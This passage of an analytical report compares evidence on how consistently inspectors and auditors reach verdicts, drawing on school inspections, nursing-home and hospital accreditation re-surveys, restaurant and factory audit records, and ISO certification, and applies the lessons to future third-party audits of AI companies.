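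The inspectors also noted their provisional views at points during the day. At 20 schools, both recorded a view at the first point, and they agreed at 15. Three of the five disagreements had disappeared by the end of the day. At one of these three schools, the second inspector wanted a full inspection by 10:15 a.m., after hearing unconvincing answers about safeguarding from the chair of governors. The lead inspector was touring classrooms then, but later heard pupils' worries about bullying and reached the same decision. This is encouraging for audits of AI companies because it shows that two people can start from different evidence and still find the same weakness.

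The two remaining disagreements had different causes. At one school, both inspectors heard the same presentation from its leaders, but the lead inspector thought the school might be outstanding, while the other could not confirm that it was still good. At the other school, the lead inspector toured classrooms with the headteacher and spoke to the chair of governors, while the second inspector had a less senior member of staff and another governor instead. Full inspections later rated both schools good.

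It is less clear how independent the 22 agreements were. Observers attended only four of the inspections. At one of these, the inspectors had to carry out the same activities together and discussed converting the inspection before they decided to do so, yet the school still counts among the 22. Some decisions were also easy. For example, one school's headteacher had already concluded that it needed to improve.

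Only Ofsted's directly employed inspectors took part, and only in fairly large primary schools. Tes, an education magazine, pointed out that schools worry more about the inspectors Ofsted hires on contract. Terry Pearson, in a reader's comment on Schools Week's *Ofsted's worrying reliability findings won't comfort heads who get the call*, argued that flaws in the method made the result useless as a sign of reliability, and added that a later Ofsted test had produced much worse results. Ofsted had warned against applying the 2017 figures to its other inspections.

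### A few broad standards or many detailed ones

The Dutch researchers mostly responded to disagreement by making their items more specific. The Braithwaites argue that regulators who keep doing this can make inspections less consistent.

Their evidence comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards on matters such as whether a home had a "homelike environment" and whether staff respected residents' dignity. The Braithwaites at first expected inspectors to rate such standards unreliably. To test this, they sent an independent rater, an experienced nurse, to 50 homes at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The team and the rater scored each standard as met, action required or urgent action required, and did not discuss the standards during the visit.

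The reliability coefficient for the homes' total scores was 0.93 before the two sides conferred. They gave the homelike environment the same rating in 88% of homes. Easy passes don't explain this agreement. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the ratings were "met", and the two sides agreed on failures as often as on passes. Their disagreements came from collecting different information about as often as from interpreting the standard differently. If that ratio holds elsewhere, a study that gives auditors the same folder of evidence would miss about half of the disagreements.

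American teams, who had far more detailed rules, agreed less often in the studies that the Braithwaites reviewed. When two teams inspected 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts at the same time, they agreed on 58% of the deficiencies that either team found. In Tennessee a second team visited 21 homes after a one-day interval. It cited only 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited, although it found twice as many deficiencies overall. In Wisconsin a federal team followed the state inspectors about a month later, and the two agreed on 8% of deficiencies.

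The Braithwaites' explanation starts with the number of rules. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards, and state rules brought the total to over a thousand for most American inspectors, more than anyone could keep in mind. The Braithwaites watched teams find a problem first and then search for a numbered rule to cite. At the end, the team leader ticked "met" for the remaining rules without reading them.

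The rules a team cited therefore depended partly on chance. Nurses tended to find nursing deficiencies, and pharmacists tended to find pharmacy deficiencies. One inappropriate use of restraint might breach rules on restraint, doctors' orders, residents' choices and freedom of movement, so the number of citations depended on how long the team searched. Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards, list the evidence for and against each, and go back for more if they had too little. They also had to explain every rating to the home's managers. The Braithwaites argued that trying to make each part of an inspection reliable makes the inspection as a whole unreliable.

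The Australian and American figures measure different things, which explains part of the gap between the countries. Suppose two American teams each cite violations of 20 out of 500 rules, and five of those citations are the same. Each team has confirmed only 25% of the other's citations, as in Tennessee, but they have given the same rating on 470 rules, or 94%. The difference in measures probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the Australian raters also agreed well about failures.

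It is also hard to credit the raters' agreement to the breadth of the standards alone. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the Australian standards together, and 93% of the directors of nursing had attended a course on them. The homes were small, with a median of 38 beds. Only two independent raters took part, and each comparison was within a single state. The Braithwaites suspected serious inconsistency between states. This suggests that raters could apply the words "homelike environment" consistently because a particular group of people had settled what they meant. Auditors of AI companies have no such shared reading yet, and a broad requirement for "adequate" safety governance would not give them one.

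The item-level results are mixed. In Uganda, objective measures produced more agreement than subjective ones, and the Dutch researchers traced disagreement to vague wording. Both findings count against broad standards. But precise wording did not guarantee agreement. The Dutch item on care meetings at admission has exact bands, such as 25–49% of patients within 24 hours, yet pairs of auditors gave the same score less often on it than on "healing environment". Perhaps they had to estimate the percentage from incomplete records. Using few criteria does not always produce agreement either, since Tuijn and colleagues found that Dutch inspectors with a lightly structured form raised very different topics.

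These results are easier to reconcile if the number of requirements and the precision of each one are separate choices. The American experience is mainly evidence against long lists, and the Ugandan figures are evidence for precise items, so a regulator could use a short list of precise items. *Fudging the nudge*, Ho's study of restaurant grading, recommends a similar approach, with simpler score sheets and short, frequent inspections of a few randomly chosen, measurable points, such as the temperature of three food items. Ho cites the Braithwaites in support, though they thought Australian inspections were more consistent partly because inspectors there did not use random sampling. Food inspection has room to improve, since paired inspectors in Seattle and King County disagreed 60% of the time.

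A short list of precise items may leave out what matters most. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) concedes that a standard list of yes-or-no questions might make school inspections more reliable, but doubts it would be a good way to judge education. An auditor can easily check for a signature at an AI developer, but a regulator mainly wants to know whether the safety team can stop a launch. The Australian method of writing down the evidence for and against seems better suited to that question. But American consumer groups pressed for detailed rules because they thought vague ones were unenforceable. An AI company facing a penalty could make the same complaint about a broad standard.

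### Small samples and shared visits

Paired inspections are too expensive for most researchers to run many of them, so their results are imprecise. Agreement at 22 of 24 schools gives a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 98%. For the Ugandan district inspectors, three matches out of eight give an interval from 14% to 69%, and for the central inspectors, eight out of eight give 68% to 100%. The real uncertainty in the Ugandan figures is larger, because only four inspectors of each kind took part and each visited two pharmacies.

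The inspectors also know that researchers are comparing them. They may take more care than usual, or avoid ratings that a colleague might not share. Some may confer, as the Australian surveyors did under what Greenfield and colleagues call "the pressure of the study". A few of the school inspectors told Ofsted that they found it reassuring to reach the same decision as a colleague. Agreement in these studies is therefore probably higher than it would be between inspectors who didn't expect to be compared.

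A shared visit also removes much of the variation in what each inspector would have looked for. In Uganda, the reference inspector chose which patients, medicine labels and stock records everyone examined. The school inspectors heard the same opening presentation, shaped by the lead inspector's questions. Suppose two auditors interview an AI company's executive together, and one asks about a research model that never went through the release gate. The other then learns about it too. The study would record that both auditors found the problem, though the second might have missed it on her own.

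Sharing a site can also create disagreement, as it did at the school where the second inspector could not see the headteacher or the chair of governors. Ofsted considered sending its inspectors on different days, which would have given both full access. It decided against this because the second inspector might learn the first's conclusions, and because the first visit would have given the school practice for the second.

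## Checks by a second team after the first has left

US regulators use the design that Ofsted rejected. They send a second team to some nursing homes and hospitals after the first has left, then compare the two teams' findings.

A later visit by a second team tests more of the first team's work than a shared visit can. The first team inspects as it normally would, with no colleague from the second team to learn from or agree with, and the second team has to find its own evidence. At the AI company, a second auditor who arrived alone a month later would hear about the research model that bypassed the release gate only if he asked the right question.

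But the company would have changed in that month. Suppose he finds a seventh release that nobody signed for. If the company launched it after the first auditor left, she didn't miss it. The late signature on the sixth release was already in the files, so she could have reported it. Anyone who re-inspects a site has to check whether a problem existed during the first visit before counting it as one the first team missed.

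### Federal re-inspections of nursing homes

State agencies inspect American nursing homes about once a year for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme. Federal surveyors then re-inspect a small share of the homes. *Nursing Homes* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how these re-inspections worked. The law required the federal team to arrive within two months of the state inspection, and CMS had narrowed the gap to between 10 and 30 working days. The federal team's sample had to include at least half of the residents whose care the state team had examined, and the federal team was supposed to be the same size as the state team.

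The federal surveyors compared the two sets of findings only after finishing their own inspection. For each deficiency the state team had not cited, they answered yes or no to whether the state team should have cited it, given the evidence available at the time. If the deficiency concerned a resident who had moved in since the state inspection, for example, the answer could be no, and it would not count as a miss.

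The overlapping sample makes that question easier to answer because both teams examined many of the same people, but it also makes the second inspection less independent. If a state team misses a problem because it chose residents who don't have it, a federal team that has to examine many of the same residents is less likely to find it.

Federal teams did 1,139 of these re-inspections in fiscal years 2002 to 2008. In 161 of them (14%), they found that the state team had missed at least one serious deficiency, meaning one that had harmed residents or put them at risk of death or serious injury. In about 70%, they found that the state team had missed at least one less serious deficiency, meaning one with the potential for more than minimal harm. The yearly share of re-inspections that found a missed serious deficiency ranged from 11.1% to 17.5%, with no clear trend.

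A 14% miss rate is high given that state inspectors cited serious deficiencies at only about one in five homes in 2007, according to GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008). The deficiencies they missed most often concerned quality of care, such as preventing pressure sores and making sure residents ate and drank enough.

State teams also cited some deficiencies but graded them too low. Counting these cases raises the national figure only from 14% to 15.5%, so most of the understatement came from deficiencies that state teams did not cite at all. State teams had given a lower grade to 87 deficiencies that federal teams considered serious, but federal teams judged only 32 of those lower grades to be mistakes.

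The share of re-inspections that found a missed serious deficiency varied widely between states. It was at least a quarter in six states, and was highest in South Dakota, at 36%. In seven others, federal teams found no such misses between 2002 and 2007. Small samples make these differences less certain. South Dakota's rate comes from 5 of 14 re-inspections (95% confidence interval 16% to 61%). A state that missed serious deficiencies at the national rate would have about a one-in-eight chance of having no misses found in 14 re-inspections.

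### Why the state teams missed things

GAO later surveyed the state inspectors. Its report *Nursing Homes* (2009) includes answers from 2,340 inspectors, 61% of those eligible, and from the directors of 50 state agencies. GAO excluded Pennsylvania's inspectors from the analysis because a state official had told them not to respond.

Forty-six percent of surveyors and 36% of directors said that weaknesses in the inspection method, such as too many tasks, contributed to understatement. This fits the Braithwaites' complaint about long lists of rules. Nearly three-quarters of directors said they were always or frequently short of staff, and nearly two-thirds said that inexperienced surveyors at least sometimes caused understatement.

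These are opinions, but GAO could compare some of them with the re-inspection results. About 29% of surveyors in the nine states with the most understatement said their initial training had not prepared them to grade deficiencies properly, compared with 16% in ten states with little understatement. The gap suggests that training matters, though the states may differ in other ways. Supervisors reviewed inspections with serious findings more often than those with lesser ones, although state teams understated the lesser deficiencies most often.

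Some surveyors described pressure not to report what they found. In five states, 40% of surveyors said their agency had at least one practice of not citing certain deficiencies. In four states, more than 40% said the process for settling disputes favoured the homes' operators over residents' welfare. Directors in seven states said pressure from the industry or legislators might have compromised inspections. A surveyor who expects a manager to delete a finding may not bother to write it down, and a second team would then record a miss even though she saw the problem.

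### The programme since 2008

GAO's figures end in 2008, and no later national miss rate seems to be public. CMS's *Guidance for Federal Monitoring Surveys (FMS)* (2026) still requires re-inspections, at least 180 in fiscal year 2026 compared with 163 in 2008. Most other federal checks can be support visits, in which a federal surveyor accompanies and coaches the state team. Many states need only two re-inspections a year, and at that rate it would take seven years to match South Dakota's 14.

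A miss rate from the current programme would not be comparable with the old 14% because some of the rules have changed. The federal team now has 60 calendar days, and it should mark a deficiency as one the state team should have cited only when there is "clear evidence" that it was present during the state inspection. A state agency can challenge the findings once, in writing, but CMS decides the outcome. CMS also aims for 60% of re-inspections to follow complaint investigations instead of routine inspections.

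The second team's independence is also less clear. States and CMS both now rely on contractors to fill staffing gaps. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States' Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026), an audit by the federal health department's inspector general, found that some contractors inspect homes for states and also re-inspect homes for CMS. The auditors checked whether the same surveyor had done both inspections in any of the 167 federal re-inspections from fiscal year 2023, but they did not publish the result. Even if the surveyors were different people, a contractor has little reason to expose mistakes by its own staff.

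### Private accreditors and the disparity rate

American hospitals can qualify for Medicare payments by passing either a state inspection or one by a private accreditor, which they pay. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission. Until March 2020, state agencies checked the accreditors' work by fully re-inspecting a sample of facilities within 60 days, without knowing what the accreditor had found. If the state team found a serious deficiency, the hospital lost the status it had gained through accreditation until it fixed the problem.

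CMS summarised the results in a disparity rate, the percentage of all re-inspections in which the state team found a serious deficiency and the accreditor had not cited a comparable one. The federal regulation gives an example in which state teams re-inspect 200 facilities and find serious deficiencies at 60. The accreditor found comparable deficiencies at 22 of those, so the disparity rate is (60 − 22) / 200, or 19%.

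The last full year of results was fiscal year 2019, which CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) includes:

| | Re-inspections | State team found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals** | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% |
| **Psychiatric hospitals** | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% |
| **Small rural hospitals** | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| **Outpatient surgery centres** | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% |
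| **Hospices** | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% |
| **Home health agencies** | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% |

The hospital rate was 45% in fiscal year 2020, based on 40 re-inspections before the pandemic stopped the programme. State teams carried out none in 2021.

The rate of misses is much lower for home health agencies than for hospitals, mainly because home health agencies have fewer serious deficiencies to miss. The rate divides the misses by all re-inspections, including those in which the state team found nothing serious. State teams found serious deficiencies at only 8 of the 84 home health agencies, and the accreditors had missed something at 7 of those 8. Accreditors had missed something at 42 of the 48 hospitals where state teams found serious deficiencies, which is the same proportion. CMS explains that many of the deficiencies at other facilities concern the building, whereas home health agencies treat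 patients at home.

The rate is also harsh because CMS counts a whole inspection as a miss even if the accreditor cited three of the four serious deficiencies that the state team found. In 2020, the Joint Commission's disparity rate for psychiatric hospitals was 100%, although it had cited some of the same problems as the state team at all five hospitals. But CMS gives the accreditor credit for citing a comparable deficiency even if it graded the problem as minor, so the rate leaves out most disagreement about severity.

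Rates for individual accreditors are often too imprecise to help a hospital or a regulator choose between them. DNV, a smaller accreditor, had a rate of 67% for hospitals in 2020, compared with 38% for the Joint Commission. But DNV's figure comes from nine re-inspections, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 88%.

CMS also argues that small samples can raise the rate, and compares 12 misses in 77 re-inspections (16%) with 12 misses in 38 (32%). This is a poor argument, because an accreditor re-inspected half as often would normally have about half as many misses. A small sample makes the rate less precise but does not raise it.

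### What the second team can prove

Accreditors and others who commented on CMS's plans to change the programme objected that the two teams see a facility at different times, so any changes a hospital made right after the accreditor left could affect the disparity rate. They could, but repairs would lower the rate, since a state team can't find a fault that the hospital has already fixed. Only new faults would raise it, for example if staff became less careful once the inspectors had gone.

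The nursing home programme deals with this by considering each deficiency separately. For hospitals, CMS's analysis assumed that a serious deficiency found by the state team had also been there up to 60 days earlier. That is more plausible for a missing fire wall, which was almost certainly missing two months earlier, than for a blocked exit, which may be new. In 2019, the disparity rate for the Joint Commission's hospitals was 23% for the building and 31% for health and safety, so building deficiencies can account for only part of the problem.

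An audit of an AI company would have an advantage here because many of the records are dated. A second auditor could check what the same six release files contained on the day the first auditor visited. Interviews would be harder to repeat, since an executive who has already answered questions about the late signature will be better prepared the second time.

The choice of sites also limits how widely the figures apply. GAO warned that its results could not be projected to all nursing homes, because CMS did not select state inspections at random. Under the 2026 guidance, CMS's regional offices are to give priority to homes with a history or other signs of poor compliance. This makes sense if the aim is to protect residents, but the state team has more to miss in homes with more deficiencies, so the miss rate will probably be higher than in a random sample. The hospital sample was meant to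 be representative, though accreditors' schedules and state budgets also shaped it.

A deeper problem is that both programmes treat the second team as right. Suppose a hospital has one serious fault, and each of two equally skilled teams has a 60% chance of finding it. The second team will find the fault after the first has missed it in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases. If the hospital has three such faults, and the teams find each one independently, the second team will find at least one that the first missed in 56% of cases. An accreditor could therefore have a disparity rate of 56% while being just as skilled as the state team that checked it. The result would be the same if the teams visited in the opposite order.

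State agencies are also an odd standard for judging accreditors. CMS treats their findings as correct when they inspect a hospital after an accreditor, but federal teams that checked the same agencies' nursing home inspections found that they had missed serious deficiencies 14% of the time.

The published figures don't show whether accreditors are too lenient or inspections are just unreliable, because CMS reports how often the accreditor missed what the state team found, but not how often the state team missed what the accreditor found. Without the full two-by-two table, nobody can calculate kappa. CMS could have learned more by sometimes sending the state team first. If accreditors had then found just as many faults that the state team had missed, the disparity rate would mostly have reflected chance.

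Still, accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency at 93 of the 107 facilities where state teams found any in 2019. Some of those deficiencies were probably new, and the all-or-nothing rule inflates the count, but a regulator should hesitate to treat a clean report from one team as proof that nothing serious is wrong.

### Watching the first team instead

CMS has now abandoned the second survey for accreditors. In 2018 it began testing direct observation, in which government surveyors accompany the accreditor's team and assess its work. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a rule published in June, makes direct observation the only routine check from June 2027 and removes the disparity rate from the regulations. Most commenters on the check wanted CMS to phase out or abandon the second surveys. They objected to the burden of two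 full inspections within 60 days, the shortage of government surveyors, and the time gap between the surveys. Accreditors had an obvious interest in ending the use of an unflattering statistic, but CMS accepted that the two surveys had never been a one-to-one comparison.

The new measure is called the process disparity rate. Observers count how many of Medicare's conditions the accreditor should have examined and how many it did examine:

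process disparity rate = (expected − observed) / expected

If an accreditor examines 75 of 100 conditions, its rate is 25%. In the first pilot, the average for 11 hospital inspections was 10%. The new rate measures only how many conditions accreditors fail to examine, not whether they reach the right verdict, so the drop from the earlier 42% does not mean that they have improved. An accreditor could examine every condition, miss every fault and still get the best possible rate, 0%. At the AI company, an observer would record that the auditor had examined the release gate, even if she had not noticed the late signature.

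The Joint Commission describes a version closer to the old measure. This version counts the inspections where observers find a serious deficiency and the accreditor cites nothing comparable. It would at least test the verdict, though both sides would be relying on the same visit.

Observing inspectors can show why they miss problems, which a second survey cannot. During the first pilot, observers saw some accreditors keep to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more investigation. Some asked yes-or-no questions, which could leave subtle but systemic problems undetected. Others may have accepted spoken assurances without checking them against documents or what they could see. An AI auditor who takes an executive's word that the release gate works would make the same mistake, and an observer could correct her on the spot.

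But a government surveyor's presence may make inspectors more careful, as in the paired studies. CMS had worried instead that accreditors would send their best teams, and was reassured when the same surveyors seldom reappeared in the later pilot. CMS wants the observations to be unannounced, but during the pilots it told accreditors in advance so that the two teams could arrive together, and it may still have to. One accreditor complained that observers had marked it down for not using the observers' preferred methods, which CMS had never required.

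There is some evidence that observation and re-inspection give different answers. GAO found that observers had given worse than average ratings for investigation and analysis to six of the nine states whose inspectors most often missed serious deficiencies in nursing homes. The other three had not received such low ratings, so observation alone might not have identified them.

CMS originally proposed to keep both checks for accreditors. As an example of how to combine them, it used 2018 data to sort Medicare's conditions by whether observers were satisfied with the accreditors' methods and whether state inspections had confirmed the accreditors' findings. On six conditions, including emergency services and medical staff, the observers were satisfied but the state inspections did not match the accreditors' findings. From 2027, only inspections prompted by complaints will routinely be able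 to reveal such a mismatch.

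## What large inspection records show about strict and lenient auditors

Few regulators can afford to inspect many sites twice, but most keep records of thousands of ordinary inspections. Over the years, different inspectors visit the same site and each inspector visits many sites, so researchers can use these records to estimate stringency, an inspector's general tendency to find more or fewer faults than others would. Their samples are hundreds of times larger than those in the studies of paired inspections, so they can detect differences of a few per cent.

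### Separating the inspector from the site

Suppose auditor A records an average of three nonconformities per AI company and auditor B records six. B may be stricter, or B may have worse clients. One way to find out is to compare their records at the companies both have audited. If A averages four there and B averages five, B finds 25% more at the same companies, and the rest of the gap probably comes from their other clients.

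Researchers usually make this comparison with a statistical model that includes fixed effects, which give each site its own baseline. In simplified form:

log(expected violations) = site + inspector + circumstances

The site term accounts for anything about the site that stays the same, such as its industry, but not for changes between visits. Companies tend to fix faults after an audit, so the second auditor will usually find fewer, and the model also has to include the order of the visits.

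Random assignment would allow a fairer comparison, because each inspector would get a similar mix of sites. Very few agencies assign inspectors randomly, so researchers look for assignment rules unrelated to how bad a site is. A manager who sends whoever is free that week and speaks the local language comes close to random assignment.

A higher count also has to mean a better inspection. Researchers generally assume that inspectors miss violations but do not invent them, since an inspector needs evidence to cite one. On that assumption, the inspector who finds more is closer to the truth. But an inspector can raise the count by citing one problem under several rules, as in the American nursing homes. Experienced government inspectors sometimes decline to cite a trivial breach that a newcomer would write up, and the records contain no gold standard for deciding which of them was right.

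### Tired inspectors and the previous visit

Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. They gave every combination of inspector and establishment its own baseline, so they compared an inspector's visit to a restaurant with the same inspector's other visits to it. This removes any lasting difference in strictness between inspectors. What remains is how much one inspector's stringency changes from visit to visit:

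| Circumstance | Change in violations cited |
|---|---|
| **Each inspection already done that day** | −3.15% |
| **Visit likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time** | −5.07% |
| **Each violation cited at the previous establishment** | +1.51% |
| **Previous establishment had at least two more violations than at its last inspection** | +8% |

Inspectors were tougher after visiting a place that had got worse, but no more lenient after visiting one that had improved.

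Ibanez and Toffel found almost no relation between a restaurant's past violations and its place in the day's schedule, so fatigue is a more likely explanation for the first result than inspectors saving cleaner restaurants for the afternoon. Visits at risk of running late were to restaurants with worse records (3.1 past violations on average, compared with 2.3 elsewhere), which should have made the effect of rushing harder to detect. The evidence for that effect is still the weakest of the four, because it is no longer statistically significant once the model controls for the hour of the day.

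All these effects are small for a single restaurant. An inspector on the fourth visit of the day would cite about 9% fewer violations than on the first. Since the average inspection finds 2.4 violations, that is about one missed violation in every four or five such visits. Figures in Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* show that only 9% of inspections in their sample were the inspector's fourth or later that day. According to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018), one violation more or less than the average is a 42% difference. A single judgment call therefore matters much more to one restaurant than the inspector's schedule does.

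The published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, gives a larger estimate. Inspectors would detect 11% more violations if their schedules no longer made them less thorough and if the carry-over from previous visits doubled. A manager could fix the scheduling problem by limiting inspections to one or two a day. Doubling the carry-over is harder to imagine, because inspectors would have to act as if every previous visit had been to a much worse site.

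The online supplement converts the 11% into 56,471 fewer hospital admissions a year across the United States, based on an earlier study of Los Angeles in which admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% as restaurants' hygiene scores rose by 5%. The Los Angeles figure is doubtful, Ho explains, because the county began grading restaurants after a television exposé and, at about the same time, hired twenty inspectors and closed restaurants at three times the previous rate. The effect of the grades themselves is therefore uncertain.

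An audit of an AI company takes weeks, so the effects of afternoon fatigue would probably average out, but the effects of the auditor's previous audit might not. An auditor who has just found that one company's engineers bypassed the release gate may look harder for the same thing at the next company than an auditor who has just come from a well-run client.

### Who audits the factory, and who pays

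Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied a commercial auditing market, which looks more like the one now forming around AI than government restaurant inspection does. Large brands hire auditing firms to check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. One of the largest of these firms gave the researchers its records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

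Each factory had its own baseline, so the researchers were comparing audits of the same factory by different teams. The firm told them that it chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. An average audit found 6.5 violations, and the differences were:

| Feature of the audit | Change in number of violations |
|---|---|
| **Supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand** | −0.6 |
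| **A team member has audited the factory before** | −0.3 |
| **All-female team, compared with all-male** | +0.35 |
| **Mixed team, compared with all-male** | nearly +0.5 |
| **Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member** | +0.14 |

Experience mattered more than any factor in the table. The published coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the firm would report roughly 20% more violations than a team whose longest-serving member had one. Each additional year adds less. Training in auditing skills helped, but a graduate degree made no detectable difference.

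Short and colleagues can't tell whether female auditors found more violations or were more willing to record them. Auditors told them that most factory workers were women and most managers were men, and that female workers spoke more openly to female auditors. If that explains the difference, the two teams hear different evidence, and an experiment that gives both teams the same folder would not reveal it.

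Several managers at auditing firms said that sending the same auditor back could make an audit quicker and cheaper, and few worried about the risk. A returning auditor may recheck the problems found last time and overlook new ones, or may have grown friendly with the managers being audited. AI companies will soon face the same problem if they need an audit every year and only a few people are competent to do it.

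Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. This comparison is imperfect because a factory might have started paying for its own audits at about the time its conditions improved. But the brands nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested they did not base the decision on the factory's record. A trial described below tests the effect of payment more directly by changing who paid the auditors.

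The researchers counted only the kinds of violation that the firm said its auditors interpreted in the same way everywhere. This excluded some of the hardest judgments, such as those about workers' right to organise, on which auditors probably differ more. The counts also give every violation equal weight, so a locked emergency exit counts the same as an inadequate first-aid kit. An auditor who finds six small faults and misses the exit therefore looks stricter in this kind of study than one who finds only the exit. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of people at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked exits, a few weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions.

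### Certification bodies with different results

All the factory audits came from one firm, so they can't show differences between firms. Researchers at the University of Göttingen studied such differences in German food certification for *The reliability of third-party certification in the food chain* (2009). Their main example was QS (Quality and Safety), a scheme that covers about 90% of the pigs and poultry slaughtered in Germany and involves some 38,000 audits a year. They analysed the scheme's database and held a workshop with the certification bodies responsible for 85% of its farm audits.

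Albersmeier, Schulze and Spiller (2010), in *System Dynamics in Food Quality Certifications*, report that audit results differed between certification bodies and between individual auditors, both in QS and in the International Food Standard, a scheme for food processors. They give two possible explanations: that auditors differ in ability and in how intensively they check, or that some depend on their clients for income and issue what they call "courtesy certificates".

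The second explanation is that certification bodies depend financially on the companies they audit, which usually choose and pay them. Competition pushes prices down, and a certification body may offer the first audit below cost to win a client. It then has to keep that client for years to recover the loss, and it can save money by making its audits shorter. In QS, a slaughterhouse company or a farmers' marketing association can choose the auditor for several hundred farms at once, so a certification body that annoys one customer could lose hundreds of audits.

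Comparing audits of large and small clients should help tell the two explanations apart. Poorly trained auditors would miss faults at both, while a certification body afraid of losing business would be most lenient with its largest clients. The Göttingen group did not settle the question and described its database study as a source of first hypotheses. The factory audits suggest that both explanations are partly right, since auditors with more training and experience reported more violations, and those paid by the supplier reported fewer.

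Letting companies choose their auditors can also hide differences in stringency. If farms with problems seek out the most lenient certification body, its auditors will inspect the worst farms and may record as many faults as anybody else's. The lenient body would then look normal in a ranking by faults recorded. The same could happen with AI developers, and a regulator would need to see several auditors' results for the same company to notice it.

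### Scores that stop at the pass mark

An inspector's leniency can also depend on how close the site is to a threshold, and the inspector's average would not show this. In San Diego, inspectors mark restaurants out of 100 and a restaurant needs 90 for an A. When Ho collected the latest scores in 2011, 703 restaurants had exactly 90 and two had 89. Of the 8,941 restaurants with a grade, eight had a B and none had a C.

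New York's inspectors add points for violations, so a lower score is better. In the years before the city introduced letter grades in July 2010, 1,424 inspections ended with a score of 13 and 1,784 with a score of 14. Under the new system, where 13 earned an A and 14 a B, 3,923 inspections ended with a 13 and 1,416 with a 14.

Restaurants may have caused some of this by cleaning up just enough to get an A. But San Diego's restaurants are unlikely to have aimed so precisely that hundreds scored 90 and almost none scored 89. Leniency by inspectors is another possible explanation. Decades earlier, a San Diego inspector told a newspaper that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but "I usually warn somebody at that point." An auditor who has to decide whether an AI developer has "substantially complied" with the law will face the same temptation to be lenient in close cases, and the client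 will be much larger than a restaurant.

Ho also tested how well one inspection score predicted the next. In San Diego, a restaurant's score explained about a quarter of the variation in scores at the following routine inspection. In New York, it explained less than 2%, across 14,552 restaurants. The city's health department had reported that 38% of restaurants with a score of 14 to 27 earned an A when inspectors returned, and described this as an improvement. But 39% of restaurants earned an A at their first inspection, so the department's figure is consistent with entirely random grading.

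Nobody can tell from these percentages whether two inspectors who visited the same kitchen on the same day would have given it the same grade. The visits were months apart, so the kitchen may have changed, or the second inspector may have arrived at a busier time. Inspectors in both cities also seem to have been able to look up the previous score. Starting from that score may partly explain San Diego's consistency, but it can't easily explain why New York's inspectors were so much less consistent.

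Ho recommends that health departments adjust scores for the inspector's strictness, because a good score from a tough inspector means more than the same score from an easy one. They could also publish the probability that a restaurant would earn an A on another day. Both would be fairer than a letter grade alone, but they require enough inspections by each inspector to estimate how strict that inspector is.

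### How much the known causes explain

The evidence is strongest for the effects of experience and familiarity, because the restaurant and factory studies both found them when comparing inspections of the same site. Inspectors cited more violations as they gained experience, and fewer when they returned to a place they had inspected before (11% fewer in restaurants and 4% in factories). The evidence on training and on who pays comes from only one firm, but covers a very large number of audits. The evidence on fatigue and carry-over also comes from careful comparisons, though the effects are modest.

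Even together, these causes don't explain much. An all-male team with a returning member, at a factory that pays for its own audit, would report about 16% fewer violations than an all-female team of newcomers paid by the brand. That is a difference of roughly one violation, which could decide a borderline case but is small compared with the disagreements in the paired and repeated inspections.

Two auditors can be equally strict and still disagree. Like the two equally skilled hospital teams, they may each find about half of a company's faults, but not the same half. Their average fault counts would match, so no analysis of their records would show a difference in strictness.

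AI auditing is also too small a field for this method. If an average audit finds 6.5 violations, a researcher would need about 1,500 audits with a returning auditor and 1,500 without to detect a 4% difference like the one for returning auditors, even if the audits otherwise varied only by chance. At one audit a year for each of the 12 companies that Homewood and colleagues counted, collecting them would take 250 years. Detecting the 8% difference linked to who pays would require about 370 audits of each kind, or roughly 60 years. For the foreseeable future, anyone who wants to know whether AI auditors agree will need to have several of them audit the same company or review the same file.

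## Interviews with and observation of ISO certification auditors

An AI company can already hire a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001. The audit uses the same method as one for ISO 9001 (quality), ISO 14001 (environment) or ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so auditors in those fields are the closest guide to how consistent AI certificates will be. Researchers have mostly studied these auditors by interviewing them, watching them work or reading their reports. This evidence can show why two auditors might reach different verdicts, but it seldom shows how often they do.

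### How a certification audit runs

A certificate lasts three years. The first audit has two stages. Auditors begin by reviewing the company's documents and checking that it is ready, then visit to see whether people follow the system. They return for shorter surveillance audits in the first and second years and a full recertification audit in the third. ISO/IEC 17021 sets the rules for certification bodies, and ISO 19011 gives guidance on how to audit.

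*Exploring hospital certification processes from the certification body's perspective* (Johannesen and Wiig, 2020) describes a site visit that starts with a meeting to confirm the plan and scope. The auditors then interview people, watch them work and read records, and present their conclusions at a closing meeting. They can't read everything, so they take samples, which ISO 19011 lets them choose by judgment or by statistical methods.

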